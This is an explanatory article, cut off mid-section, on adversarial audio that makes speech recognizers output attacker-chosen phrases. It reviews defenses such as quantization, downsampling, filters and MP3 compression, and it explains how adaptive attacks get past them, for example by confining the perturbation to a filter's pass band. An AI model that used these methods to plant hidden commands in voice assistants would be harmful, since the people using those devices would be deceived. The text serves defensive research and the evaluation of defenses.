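# Compression, resampling and filtering as defenses for speech recognition against adversarial audio

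## Adversarial audio and the idea of cleaning the input

Adversarial audio is speech or music altered slightly so that a speech recognizer, a system that turns recordings into text, transcribes it wrongly, often as a phrase the attacker chose. A listener still hears the original sentence, perhaps with a faint hiss. One family of defenses leaves the recognizer unchanged and compresses, resamples, filters or rebuilds the recording before the recognizer transcribes it. These treatments are meant to remove the alteration and keep the words.

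### How a recording becomes text

A digital recording is a list of numbers. The recorder measures the microphone's signal at regular intervals and stores each measurement, called a sample, as an integer. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 samples a second at 16 bits each, so a sample can hold any value from -32,768 to 32,767. Four seconds of speech contain 64,000 samples, and an attacker can change all of them.

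Many recognizers first convert the waveform into spectral features by cutting it into short frames and computing each frame's energy in a set of frequency bands. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a recognizer trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Whisper uses 80 bands and 25-millisecond frames (400 samples), with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. The bands are closer together at low frequencies than at high ones, which roughly matches human hearing. The result is a mel spectrogram, which shows how the energy in each band changes over time.

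*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) introduced a design in which a neural network reads the spectral frames and, for each frame, assigns a probability to each of 29 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for nothing. The difficulty is that nobody knows which frame belongs to which letter, because people speak at different rates and marking the letters by hand would take far too long.

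Connectionist Temporal Classification, or CTC, gets around this by counting every possible alignment. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, explains the rule: take one symbol per frame, merge repeats, then delete the blanks. With ε for the blank, "h e l ε l o" becomes "hello", whereas "h e l l o o" becomes "helo", because the two l's merge. The probability of a phrase p is the sum over all alignments π that reduce to it, each alignment having the product of its per-frame probabilities, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

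$$\text{CTC}(x, p) = -\log \sum_{\pi \to p} \; \prod_i \Pr(\pi_i \mid \text{frame } i)$$

A low loss for a phrase means that the network gives it a high probability as a transcription. Suppose there are two frames and three symbols, and the network gives a, b and ε the probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the first frame and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in the second. The alignments "a a", "a ε" and "ε a" all reduce to "a", and their probabilities add up to 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.69, a loss of about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). The phrase "b" has a probability of only 0.08, a loss of about 2.5. Real recordings have far too many alignments to list (almost 10<sup>40</sup> for 50 characters in 100 frames), but dynamic programming computes the sum quickly by merging alignments that have reached the same point.

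A system can produce text by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame and reduces the resulting sequence, or by beam search, which keeps several candidate phrases as it decodes. A separate language model often helps with the choice. Without one, the network of Hannun and colleagues wrote "bostin" for "boston".

Whisper does not use CTC. Its decoder writes the text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the audio and the text so far. The corresponding loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative log-probability of each piece of the desired transcript. The difference does not matter much to an attacker, because both losses are smooth functions of the network's output. The calculus used to adjust a network's weights during training can also compute how either loss would change if any one of those 64,000 samples moved up or down a little.

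### The basic targeted attack

The attacker adds a signal, the perturbation δ, to the original recording x. An untargeted attack only tries to cause transcription errors, while a targeted attack forces the system to output a particular phrase t. Targeted attacks are harder, but much more useful to someone who wants a voice assistant to carry out a command.

The attack on which most of the literature about input-cleaning defenses builds comes from Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. It is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the recognizer's weights and can compute gradients through it. To say how loud a perturbation was, they compared its peak with the peak of the recording, in decibels:

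$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

The loudness of a perturbation is measured in decibels relative to the speech, and more negative values are quieter. A perturbation that peaks at 100 in speech that peaks at 10,000 has a hundredth of the amplitude, so it is at -40 dB. Differences are easy to underestimate because the scale is logarithmic. A rise of 6 dB doubles the amplitude, and a rise of 20 dB multiplies it by ten.

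The attacker's wish is then easy to write down. Find the quietest δ for which the recognizer f returns exactly the target:

$$\text{minimize } \text{dB}_x(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) = t$$

Gradient descent can't do much with this as it stands. The condition on the right is all or nothing, and text that is almost right gives no hint about which way to move the samples. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced it with the CTC loss for the target phrase, which falls gradually as the target becomes more likely. There was a second snag. Methods that minimize the peak directly tend to oscillate around a solution, so they minimized the energy of the perturbation instead and put a ceiling τ on its peak:

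$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The constant c sets how much added energy the attack accepts to make the target more likely. The attacker starts with a high ceiling τ and runs gradient descent for at most 5,000 steps. Once the recognizer outputs the target, the attacker lowers τ and continues from there, stopping when no solution fits under the ceiling.

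Carlini and Wagner tried this against DeepSpeech, Mozilla's implementation of the 2014 design, using 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and ten wrong target phrases for each. They counted a success only if the transcript matched the target exactly, and every pair succeeded. The perturbations had a mean loudness of -31 dB relative to the speech, which they compared to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. But the 95% interval ran from -45 dB to -15 dB, and at -15 dB the perturbation has more than a sixth of the amplitude of the speech. One example took about an hour to compute on a single graphics card of the time, or a few minutes each when they computed ten at once.

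They also varied the task. The right-hand column converts their figures into a peak value for a recording that itself peaks at 10,000.

| What the attacker wants | Relative loudness | Peak of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen phrase, CTC loss | -31 dB (mean) | about 280 |
| A chosen phrase, refined loss, greedy decoding only | -38 dB (mean) | about 130 |
| A chosen phrase from classical music | -20 dB (mean) | 1,000 |
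| 50 characters a second, the most DeepSpeech can output | -18 dB (mean) | about 1,260 |
| No transcript at all | below -45 dB | under 60 |

Silencing speech takes a smaller change to the audio than making a recognizer transcribe music as words. Carlini and Wagner think this also explains why long recordings are easier to attack than short ones, since the attacker can mute the sounds that don't fit the target phrase and keep some that do, instead of creating every sound from scratch.

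These numbers are now dated. Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* is discontinued, and its repository has been read-only since June 2025. The attack also worked only when the digital file went straight into the recognizer. The examples failed when they were played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. Recent experiments mostly use Whisper or wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns its features from the raw waveform. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) caution in *Hearing the Unspoken* that a weakness in one generation of recognizers may not carry over to the next.

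Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 are also vulnerable to adversarial audio. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) scaled recordings to a peak of 1 and allowed an untargeted attacker to change each sample by at most 0.001, or -60 dB relative to that peak. The share of words that the small "base" version of Whisper got wrong rose from about 5% to 38%, while wav2vec 2.0's error rate rose from about 4% to 10%. Random noise with the same limit left Whisper's error rate at about 5%. The damage therefore comes almost entirely from the perturbation's pattern rather than its size, and a cleaning step can try to disrupt that pattern.

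A weakness of relative loudness is that it depends on a single sample. A brief click and a steady hiss with the same peak get the same score, although the hiss carries far more energy. Xie and colleagues point out that such peak limits correspond poorly to what people can hear, and they use the signal-to-noise ratio instead, which compares total energies. At 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the energy of the perturbation. Unlike with relative loudness, a higher ratio means a quieter attack, and neither measure can be converted into the other without the waveforms.

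### Counting the errors

The standard measures for transcripts are the word error rate and the character error rate. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula for both as (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate the transcript from the correct text, and N is the length of the correct text in words or characters.

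Suppose a speaker says "turn the light off" and the recognizer writes "turn the lights of". Two of the four words are wrong, so the word error rate is 50%. The character error rate is 11%, because there are two errors, an extra "s" and a missing "f", in 18 characters including spaces. Near misses raise the word error rate more than the character error rate, so it matters which one a paper reports.

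The rate can exceed 100%, because a long wrong transcript can add any number of insertions. It also counts harmless differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardizing spelling and spacing first sometimes cut the measured error by up to half. Neither rate shows whether a targeted attack worked, because a transcript can be nonsense without containing the attacker's phrase. Measuring that requires the share of recordings that produce the phrase.

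### Putting a transformation in front

The defense applies an operation g, such as MP3 compression or a low-pass filter, to the input x before it reaches the recognizer f, so the system as a whole computes f(g(x)). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe a class of defenses that take this form and share the property g(x) ≈ x. The operation has to leave ordinary input more or less unchanged, otherwise the recognizer would stop working for everyone.

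The idea of cleaning the input came from work on images. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, noted that nearly all the pictures used to train image classifiers are JPEG files. A perturbation calculated pixel by pixel will probably produce an image that JPEG would never have produced, and compressing it again might make it more like the training images. They tested this on a classifier that gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6. A perturbation of one brightness step in 255 lowered that label's probability to below 0.15, and recompression raised it to just over 0.4. At five or ten steps, recompression had almost no effect.

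As a control, they took the changes that JPEG had made to each image, shuffled them across the pixels and added them as noise. The images stayed adversarial, so JPEG's effect depended on the particular structure of its changes, though they said they did not know why. They called JPEG "far from a solution".

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, were more hopeful and offered a different rationale: JPEG discards what the eye doesn't notice, and adversarial perturbations are designed to go unnoticed. In *ADAGIO*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) applied the same argument to hearing, using MP3 and the speech codec AMR. Yang and colleagues adapted other operations from the image literature, including coarser rounding of the samples and a lower sampling rate.

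Cleaning the input was appealing because the operations take little computation and the software for them already exists. The main alternative, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked examples. This takes a lot of computation and, according to Prescott and colleagues, typically helps only against the kind of perturbation used in training. A transformation needs no retraining and fits in front of any recognizer, including one whose weights the operator has never seen.

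Early results also looked good because the perturbations were fragile. The basic attack lowers its limit on the perturbation's size until the recognizer only just outputs the target phrase. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that trivial modifications, such as adding a little random noise, undo their quietest examples. Nearly any g will break such a perturbation, even if it removes nothing an attacker needs.

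### Attackers who know and attackers who don't

Whether that fragility helps the defender depends on what the attacker knows. A non-adaptive attacker computes δ against the recognizer alone, by minimizing CTC(x + δ, t), and the defender then applies g to the finished recording. An adaptive attacker accounts for the defense by minimizing CTC(g(x + δ), t) instead. The defended system computes f(g(x + δ)) in both cases, but only the adaptive attacker optimizes δ against that system.

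*ADAGIO* is a clear example of the non-adaptive test. Das and colleagues computed 500 targeted examples against DeepSpeech, of which 92.5% worked. None worked after MP3 or AMR compression. They acknowledged the limits of this test and explained that an adaptive version of the attack would be "prohibitively slow" and often fail to converge. That is a fair description of an obstacle but a weak basis for claiming security, since a determined attacker can wait or find a better method. Carlini and Wagner, whose attack Das and colleagues used, report a variant that survives MP3 compression but requires a louder perturbation.

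These defenses should be tested against an adaptive attacker because the operator installs a filter first and the attacker can then respond to it. Cryptographers have held since Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works, and a fixed MP3 step has no secret key to protect it once the attacker knows it is there. Keeping the filter secret gives some protection, but the list of plausible codecs and filters is short and an attacker can try them one after another.

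Image defenses had already run into this problem. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, invoked Kerckhoffs's principle against rival defenses and wanted their own transformations to withstand an informed adversary. However, in their main "gray-box" experiments, the attacker knew the classifier's weights but not the transformation. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense with full knowledge of it, using a substitute for the missing gradient, accuracy fell to 0%. They examined nine recent defenses, including this one. Seven relied on denying the attacker a useful gradient, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

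A non-adaptive test is still useful for ruling out defenses that fail even against attacks not designed to beat them. It also shows how a defense performs against attackers who reuse old recordings or don't know that a filter is there. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing such defenses, calls success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers also criticized reliance on non-adaptive tests, this time for defenses against malicious instructions hidden in the text that a language model reads.

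Adaptive tests can mislead too. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack works. A failed attack may mean that g removed what the attacker needed, or only that the attacker's optimizer got stuck. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose inventors had all attempted adaptive evaluations. They had to tune each attack to the defense it targeted.

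## Quantization, downsampling and filtering: what they remove and what they leave

The simplest candidates for g take only a few lines of code. Quantization and smoothing change the waveform sample by sample, while downsampling and filtering remove part of its frequency range. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), a paper on speaker recognition, still divides the standard defenses into these two groups, which it calls time-domain and frequency-domain methods.

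### Quantization

Quantization rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of a step q:

$$g(x)_i = q \cdot \text{round}(x_i / q)$$

Yang and colleagues tried quantization steps of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. A step of 256 leaves about 256 possible values on the 16-bit scale, so it amounts to storing the recording at 8 bits per sample.

Rounding is meant to remove any change much smaller than the step, but it only sometimes does. With q = 256, the levels around 1,000 are 768, 1,024 and 1,280, and the rounding switches from one to the next at the midpoints, 896 and 1,152. A sample of 1,000 becomes 1,024, and it still does if the attacker raises it by 50. A sample of 1,140 also becomes 1,024, but raising it by 30 takes it past 1,152, so it becomes 1,280 and the change grows from 30 to 256.

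How often does each of these happen? In loud passages, samples fall more or less anywhere between two midpoints, so suppose every position is equally likely. A shift δ smaller than q crosses a midpoint only if the sample was already within |δ| of it, which has probability |δ|/q. When that happens, the output jumps by a full step. The average change in the output is therefore

$$\frac{|\delta|}{q} \cdot q = |\delta|$$

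in the same direction as the original shift. On average, rounding removes nothing at all. If the attacker changes all 64,000 samples of a four-second clip by 30, about 7,500 of them jump by 256 and the other 56,500 end up where they would have been anyway. The energy of the change actually rises, by a factor of q/|δ|, or about 8.5 in this case.

We can also write the rounded recording as x + δ + e, where e is the rounding error. The perturbation δ is still present, with an error of up to 128 added to it. The typical (root mean square) size of that error is q/√12, or about 74, which is larger than many perturbations. Quantization therefore acts much like the added noise that undoes Carlini and Wagner's quietest examples. Unlike random noise, the rounding error is the same every time, and an attacker who knows q can calculate it in advance.

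The argument fails in quiet passages. Every sample between -128 and 128 becomes zero, so a faint perturbation in a pause disappears, and so does faint speech.

Telephone systems use another kind of rounding, μ-law, whose steps are narrow for quiet samples and wide for loud ones. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tried it on the "tiny" English version of Whisper. Their attack was a 0.64-second snippet placed in front of the speech, which made Whisper end its transcript before writing a word. It worked on every clip, and μ-law made no difference. This is about what one would expect. The snippet peaked at 0.005 of full scale, or about 164 on the 16-bit scale, and 8-bit μ-law has steps only 6 to 13 units wide in that range. (The formulas in the paper contain no rounding at all. If Wong and Shen ran them exactly as printed, decompressing simply restored the original waveform.)

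### Downsampling

By the sampling theorem, a recording with R samples a second can represent only frequencies below R/2. At the usual 16,000 samples a second, the range is 0 to 8,000 Hz (*Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, 2021), and at 8,000 samples a second it is 0 to 4,000 Hz. Resampling from 16,000 to 8,000 samples a second and back therefore removes everything above 4,000 Hz, both speech and perturbation.

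That is only true if the software does it properly. A 5,000 Hz tone measured 8,000 times a second produces exactly the same numbers as a 3,000 Hz tone:

$$\cos\left(2\pi \cdot 5000 \cdot \tfrac{n}{8000}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi n - 2\pi \cdot 3000 \cdot \tfrac{n}{8000}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi \cdot 3000 \cdot \tfrac{n}{8000}\right)$$

A program that just drops every second sample would move a high-frequency perturbation down into the speech band instead of removing it, an effect called aliasing. A proper resampler filters out everything above 4,000 Hz before dropping samples.

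The recognizer still expects 16,000 samples a second, so the defender has to fill the gaps again. The ideal method is sinc interpolation, which computes the signal at any time t as a weighted sum of the samples that remain:

$$x(t) = \sum_n x_n \, \frac{\sin \pi (Rt - n)}{\pi (Rt - n)}$$

Interpolation restores the number of samples but not the lost frequencies. A four-second clip has 64,000 samples again, but only 32,000 of them can vary independently. The attacker therefore has half as many values to adjust, though still a large number.

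The defender also loses some of the speech, because consonants such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy above 4,000 Hz. Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, measured this trade-off on networks that label sounds such as gunshots and clarinets. They resampled files from 32,000 samples a second to a lower rate and back.

| Lowest rate | Clean clips that keep their label | Attacked clips that regain the true label | Attacked clips that keep the attack's label |
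|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kHz | 92% | 45% | 48% |
| 16 kHz | 86% | 48% | 42% |
| 8 kHz | 55% | 42% | 28% |

Downsampling to lower rates disrupted more attacks, but at 8 kHz many of the clips got a label that was neither the correct one nor the attack's. The result also depended on the network. Resampling to 20 kHz undid about 97% of attacks on a network that read the raw waveform and 72% of attacks on a similar one that read mel spectrograms. Subramanian and colleagues suspect that the mel version relies less on high frequencies, so removing them has less effect. The percentages may not apply to speech recognition, since neither network is a speech recognizer.

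### Filters and their pass band

A filter turns some frequencies down and leaves others alone. A low-pass filter keeps what is below a cut-off, and a band-pass filter keeps a range between two cut-offs. An ordinary filter multiplies each frequency f in the recording by a fixed factor H(f). For the common Butterworth low-pass filter, the size of that factor is

$$|H(f)| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (f/f_c)^{2n}}}$$

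where f<sub>c</sub> is the cut-off and the order n sets how steeply the response falls beyond it. At the cut-off itself the amplitude is down to 71%.

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses shelf filters, which turn frequencies down without cutting them out, and sets the thresholds separately for each recording. It calculates each frame's spectral centroid, the mean of the spectrum treated as a distribution over frequencies, and takes the median over all frames, C. The filters turn down everything below 0.1 C and above 1.5 C. For a recording with a C of 1,500 Hz, that means below 150 Hz and above 2,250 Hz. The gain parameter is -30, which would divide the amplitude by about 32 if it is in decibels.

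The case for filtering is that perturbations are relatively prominent at high frequencies, where speech has little energy. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) makes this point by comparing the spectra of one sentence before and after an attack. In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) describe a student project in which a low-pass filter recovered the original label of 90% of Carlini and Wagner's examples but noticeably reduced accuracy.

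But an attack that ignores the filter has no reason to avoid high frequencies, and its use of them doesn't show that it needs them. The weakness follows from the fact that these filters are linear:

$$g(x + \delta) = g(x) + g(\delta)$$

The filter acts on the speech and the perturbation separately. If the attacker keeps δ inside the pass band, where H(f) is close to 1, then g(δ) ≈ δ and the perturbation reaches the recognizer almost unchanged. The defender can't remove that band because it contains the speech.

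*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) shows that an adversarial perturbation can work entirely within a filter's pass band. Yakura and Sakuma confined their perturbation to 1,000–4,000 Hz, a range they chose because it gave less distortion, and made DeepSpeech transcribe two music clips as any of three phrases. Each final example worked in all ten trials through a loudspeaker and all ten through a radio. The perturbations were loud, with signal-to-noise ratios between 0.2 and 13.4 dB, but they also had to survive room echo and background noise. Resampling to 8 kHz would leave such a perturbation nearly intact.

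*Dompteur* (2021) tests band-pass filters more directly. It trains Kaldi, an open-source recognizer, on filtered speech, which prevents most of the accuracy loss that filtering causes on clean input. With a 200–7,000 Hz filter, the word error rate was 5.55%, slightly lower than the 5.90% without one. The attack took the filter into account and discarded any part of the gradient outside the band.

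| Pass band | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio of the successes | Word error rate on clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–7,000 Hz | 18 of 20 | 7.8 dB | 5.9% |
| 500–7,000 Hz | 20 of 20 | 8.5 dB | 6.5% |
| 300–3,000 Hz | 11 of 20 | 7.3 dB | 6.4% |
| 500–3,000 Hz | 12 of 20 | 7.4 dB | 7.1% |

The attacks that succeeded needed about as much energy in a narrow band as in a wide one. The attacker had moved the perturbation into the frequencies that remained. Narrowing the band made some attacks fail, but each attack had at most 1,000 steps, and more steps might have let more of them succeed.

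Even an attack designed without regard to filters can add sound mostly within the speech range. Rajaratnam and colleagues put a band-pass filter in front of a classifier of short spoken commands, and the classifier's answer changed for only 40.6% of the attacked clips. When they combined the filter with five other treatments, the attacks that the combination missed had raised the clip's average frequency by 988 Hz, compared with 1,176 Hz for those it caught.

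Wong and Shen's result is harder to explain. A low-pass filter at 7,000 Hz cut the share of clips that their snippet silenced from 100% to 35%, while the error rate on clean speech was high, at about 57%, with or without the filter. They suggest that the attack may depend on frequencies around 6,500 to 7,000 Hz. But a filter at 5,000 Hz weakens every frequency more than the 7,000 Hz filter does, and the snippet still silenced 55% of clips, so removing the right frequencies can't fully explain the result. They ran most of their experiments only once, so some of this may be chance.

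### Smoothing

Smoothing replaces each sample with the mean or median of its neighborhood. Yang and colleagues take K - 1 samples on either side, so K = 4 gives a window of seven samples, or less than half a millisecond.

The mean version is a crude low-pass filter. At 16,000 samples a second, a seven-sample mean lets through 72% of the amplitude at 1,000 Hz, none at about 2,290 Hz and 21% at 3,000 Hz. It weakens speech as much as a perturbation at the same frequency.

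A median filter is good at removing isolated jumps. In the samples 10, 12, 11, 90, 13, 12, 11, the spike of 90 raises the mean to 22.7, but the median is 12. If the attacker raises all seven samples by 5, however, the median also rises by 5, so a perturbation that changes slowly from one sample to the next passes through the filter.

### Results against attackers who ignored the defense

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest early test, using three kinds of attack. The first targeted a classifier that recognizes ten one-word commands such as "yes" and "stop". Without a defense, 84% of the attacks succeeded. Downsampling to 8 kHz reduced the success rate to 3.2%, a seven-sample median filter to 2.7%, and quantization with a step of 256 to 2.1%.

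These striking results came against a very weak attack. It could change no sample by more than 5, so at most about 2% of the samples could cross a rounding midpoint. Yang and colleagues also point out that with ten commands, destroying the audio completely would reduce the attack's success to about 10% by chance. Quantization did better than that, because it left accuracy on clean commands almost unchanged (89.2% before, 89.0% after) and returned 63.8% of the attacked clips to their true label. Most of the rest got a label that was neither the true one nor the attacker's target.

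The second attack, *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), hides spoken commands in pop songs so that Kaldi recognizes them but listeners hear only music. Its success rate fell from 100% to 8% after downsampling and to 4% after quantization or median smoothing. Yang and colleagues had only 25 of these songs, so 8% is two songs and 4% is one.

Yuan and colleagues had already tested downsampling themselves, calling it "audio squeezing". They transcribed each input before and after reducing its sampling rate and flagged it if the two transcripts differed. At 0.7 times the original rate, none of the attacks fed in as files still worked, but 8% of those designed to be played over the air did. They say the input was still recognizable 91% of the time, a figure that Yang and colleagues quote as the detection rate.

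Their other defense, adding noise, stopped the file attacks but not the over-the-air ones, because Yuan and colleagues had included random noise when generating the over-the-air songs. Those songs mostly failed after downsampling, though. Making an attack robust to one kind of distortion doesn't necessarily make it robust to another, which may help a defender whose transformation the attacker hasn't guessed.

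The third attack was Carlini and Wagner's, on full sentences. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the original sentence each treatment recovered, using 50 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 50 from Common Voice. The table gives DeepSpeech's word error rates. The ratio in brackets is the error rate after treatment divided by the rate before, so a defender wants it near 1 for clean speech and as low as possible for attacked speech.

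| Treatment | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, attacked | Common Voice, clean | Common Voice, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05% | 102.8% | 27.5% | 95.9% |
| Downsampling to 8 kHz | 11.8% (3.87) | 41.2% (0.40) | 31.2% (1.13) | 69.6% (0.73) |
| Quantization, step 256 | 3.5% (1.13) | 29.1% (0.28) | 42.9% (1.56) | 70.7% (0.74) |
| Median of seven samples | 3.6% (1.18) | 35.1% (0.34) | 27.0% (0.98) | 73.6% (0.77) |

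None of the treatments restores a usable transcript. The best result, from quantization on LibriSpeech, still has 29% of the words wrong, compared with about 3% for clean speech. On Common Voice, about 70% of the words are wrong whichever treatment the defender uses.

Downsampling nearly quadrupled the error rate on clean LibriSpeech (a ratio of 3.87), compared with a ratio of 1.13 on Common Voice. Much of that gap arises because the LibriSpeech error rate was very low to begin with. In percentage points, the error rose by about 9 on LibriSpeech and 4 on Common Voice. The raw rates are a better guide than the ratios. When Yang and colleagues switched off DeepSpeech's language model, which helps select the words in the transcript, downsampling added almost 12 points on LibriSpeech (from 12.4% to 24.2%), yet the ratio fell to 1.95.

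By contrast, quantization hardly changed the error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings but raised it by 15 points on Common Voice. Yang and colleagues don't explain why, but one reason may be that the Common Voice recordings are quieter, since quantization rounds faint speech to zero.

A coarser step doesn't solve the problem either. On LibriSpeech, a step of 512 lowered the error on attacked speech slightly further, to 25.1%, but raised the error on clean speech to 12.0%. At 1,024, the error was 36.6% on attacked speech and 30.7% on clean speech, so most of it came from the rounding rather than the attack.

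All these attacks are from 2018. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, tested similar defenses against an untargeted attack on VibeVoice-ASR, a recent recognizer. They had no access to the recognizer's weights, so they computed the perturbation on other speech models, without optimizing it against any of the defenses, and relied on it also working on VibeVoice-ASR. The word error rate on English speech was 1.4% for clean recordings and 104% for attacked ones. Resampling reduced the error rate on attacked recordings to 56%, a band-pass filter to 71% and quantization to 73%.

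So a non-adaptive attack can survive these operations. A likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues, unlike Carlini and Wagner, didn't reduce the perturbation to the smallest size that still worked. Their perturbation could change each sample by up to 8/255 of full scale, about 1,000 on the 16-bit scale, and the speech had roughly 57 times as much energy as the perturbation.

### Linear, differentiable, random

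An attacker who does know about the defense needs to know how a small change to the input affects the output of g. This is straightforward to find if g is differentiable, meaning it has a usable slope at every point. Only quantization lacks one, because a tiny change to a sample almost never changes the rounded value. The slope is therefore zero except at the midpoints between rounded values, where the output jumps. None of the operations is random in its usual form, though Zhang and colleagues chose the resampling rate and the filter's center frequency at random. Yang and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past quantization, downsampling and smoothing at least 90% of the time.

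| Operation | Linear? | Differentiable? | Random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | No | No useful slope: zero almost everywhere, with jumps | No |
| Downsampling and interpolation | Yes | Yes | No, unless the rate varies |
| Low-pass or band-pass filter | Yes | Yes | No, unless the band varies |
| Shelf filters set from the centroid | Only for fixed thresholds | Almost everywhere | No |
| Mean smoothing | Yes | Yes | No |
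| Median smoothing | No | Almost everywhere | No |

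## MP3, AAC and speech codecs: discarding what people cannot hear

A codec encodes audio in fewer bits and decodes it again. Unlike a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies whether or not a listener would miss them, a codec adapts to the recording. MP3 and AAC put their errors where louder sounds mask them, while telephone codecs model the sound as human speech. Both types seemed like good ways to remove a perturbation that people can't hear, and several teams tried them between 2018 and 2020.

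### Masking

One sound masks another when it makes the other inaudible. The ear analyzes sound in overlapping frequency bands. In *Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio*, Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues put the width of these bands at about 70 Hz at the lowest frequencies and about a quarter of an octave at higher frequencies. Masking is strongest within a band and extends further towards higher frequencies than lower ones.

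A noisy sound, such as the hiss of an "s", can hide much more noise than a pure tone, such as a whistle, can. Noise becomes inaudible under other noise when it is about 6 dB weaker, or half the amplitude, but under a pure tone it must be about 30 dB weaker, or roughly a thirtieth of the amplitude.

Masking also extends in time. A loud sound masks later sounds strongly for about 10 milliseconds and weakly for up to 200, but it masks earlier sounds for at most 5 milliseconds. Together, these effects determine a masking threshold for each band at each moment, the level below which a new sound is hidden by those already present.

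### How an MP3 encoder spends its bits

The encoder starts by splitting the signal into frequency bands, which loses almost nothing. According to Brandenburg's *MP3 and AAC Explained*, MP3 uses 32 bands and divides each into 18 narrower ones, so 576 samples become 576 frequency coefficients. At 16,000 samples a second, each coefficient covers about 14 Hz and each block adds 36 milliseconds of sound.

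Next the encoder estimates the masking threshold. *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding* describes one standard method, which calculates separate thresholds for the tone-like and noise-like parts of the sound, spreads them into neighboring bands and combines them into one. The distance between the signal and the threshold in each band determines how many bits the band needs. Each extra bit per coefficient halves the rounding step and lowers the error by 6 dB, so a band 18 dB above its threshold needs roughly three bits per coefficient, while a band below its threshold needs none.

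The loss happens in the rounding. For a coefficient X and a step Δ, the encoder stores a whole number k (plus a sign), and the decoder turns it back into an approximate value:

$$k = \text{round}\left(\left(|X|/\Delta\right)^{3/4}\right), \qquad |\hat{X}| = \Delta \, k^{4/3}$$

The possible values are 0, 1, 2.5, 4.3 and 6.3 times Δ, and so on, with gaps that widen as the values grow. Around 81Δ the gap is 4Δ. Loud components therefore get larger errors, which they mask better. A lossless code then stores the numbers, using the fewest bits for the smallest ones.

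Two nested loops choose the steps. The inner loop increases Δ until the block fits into the available bits. The outer loop compares the error in each band with the masking threshold, reduces the step in any band where the error is too large, and runs the inner loop again. At a low bitrate (the number of bits per second), the loops can keep undoing each other's changes forever, so the encoder has to stop them early. When it runs out of bits, it sets some coefficients to zero, usually at high frequencies.

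For speech sampled 16,000 times a second, a bitrate of 24 kbit/s allows 864 bits for each block of 576 coefficients, or an average of 1.5 bits per coefficient. At 128 kbit/s the average is 8 bits, half of what the uncompressed file uses per sample, so the encoder needs to discard little.

This affects a perturbation much as plain quantization does. The perturbation survives on average, with a rounding error added, where the speech coefficient is large compared with Δ, but both are rounded to zero where speech and perturbation together stay below about half of Δ.

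The MP3 standard specifies the file format and the decoder but not the encoder. An encoder may use an elaborate model of hearing or none at all, so "MP3 at 64 kbit/s" can refer to many different transformations.

AAC works on the same principle as MP3, with several refinements. It has up to 1,024 coefficients per block, which separates steady tones better, and it can switch to much shorter blocks for sudden sounds. Shorter blocks help because a rounding error spreads over the whole block, including the part before the sound that caused it, and a sound barely masks what comes before it. By Brandenburg's figures, the error lasts 18.6 milliseconds in MP3's short blocks and 5.3 in AAC's, at 48,000 samples a second. AAC can also shape the error in time, which helps speech in particular, since a voice in MP3 at low bitrates can sound like two overlaid recordings of itself. On average, AAC needs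 about 70% of MP3's bitrate for the same quality.

### Codecs that model a voice

Phone calls can't wait for long blocks, so speech codecs mostly use prediction. They treat each sample as a weighted sum of the preceding ones plus a remainder:

$$x_n = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k \, x_{n-k} + e_n$$

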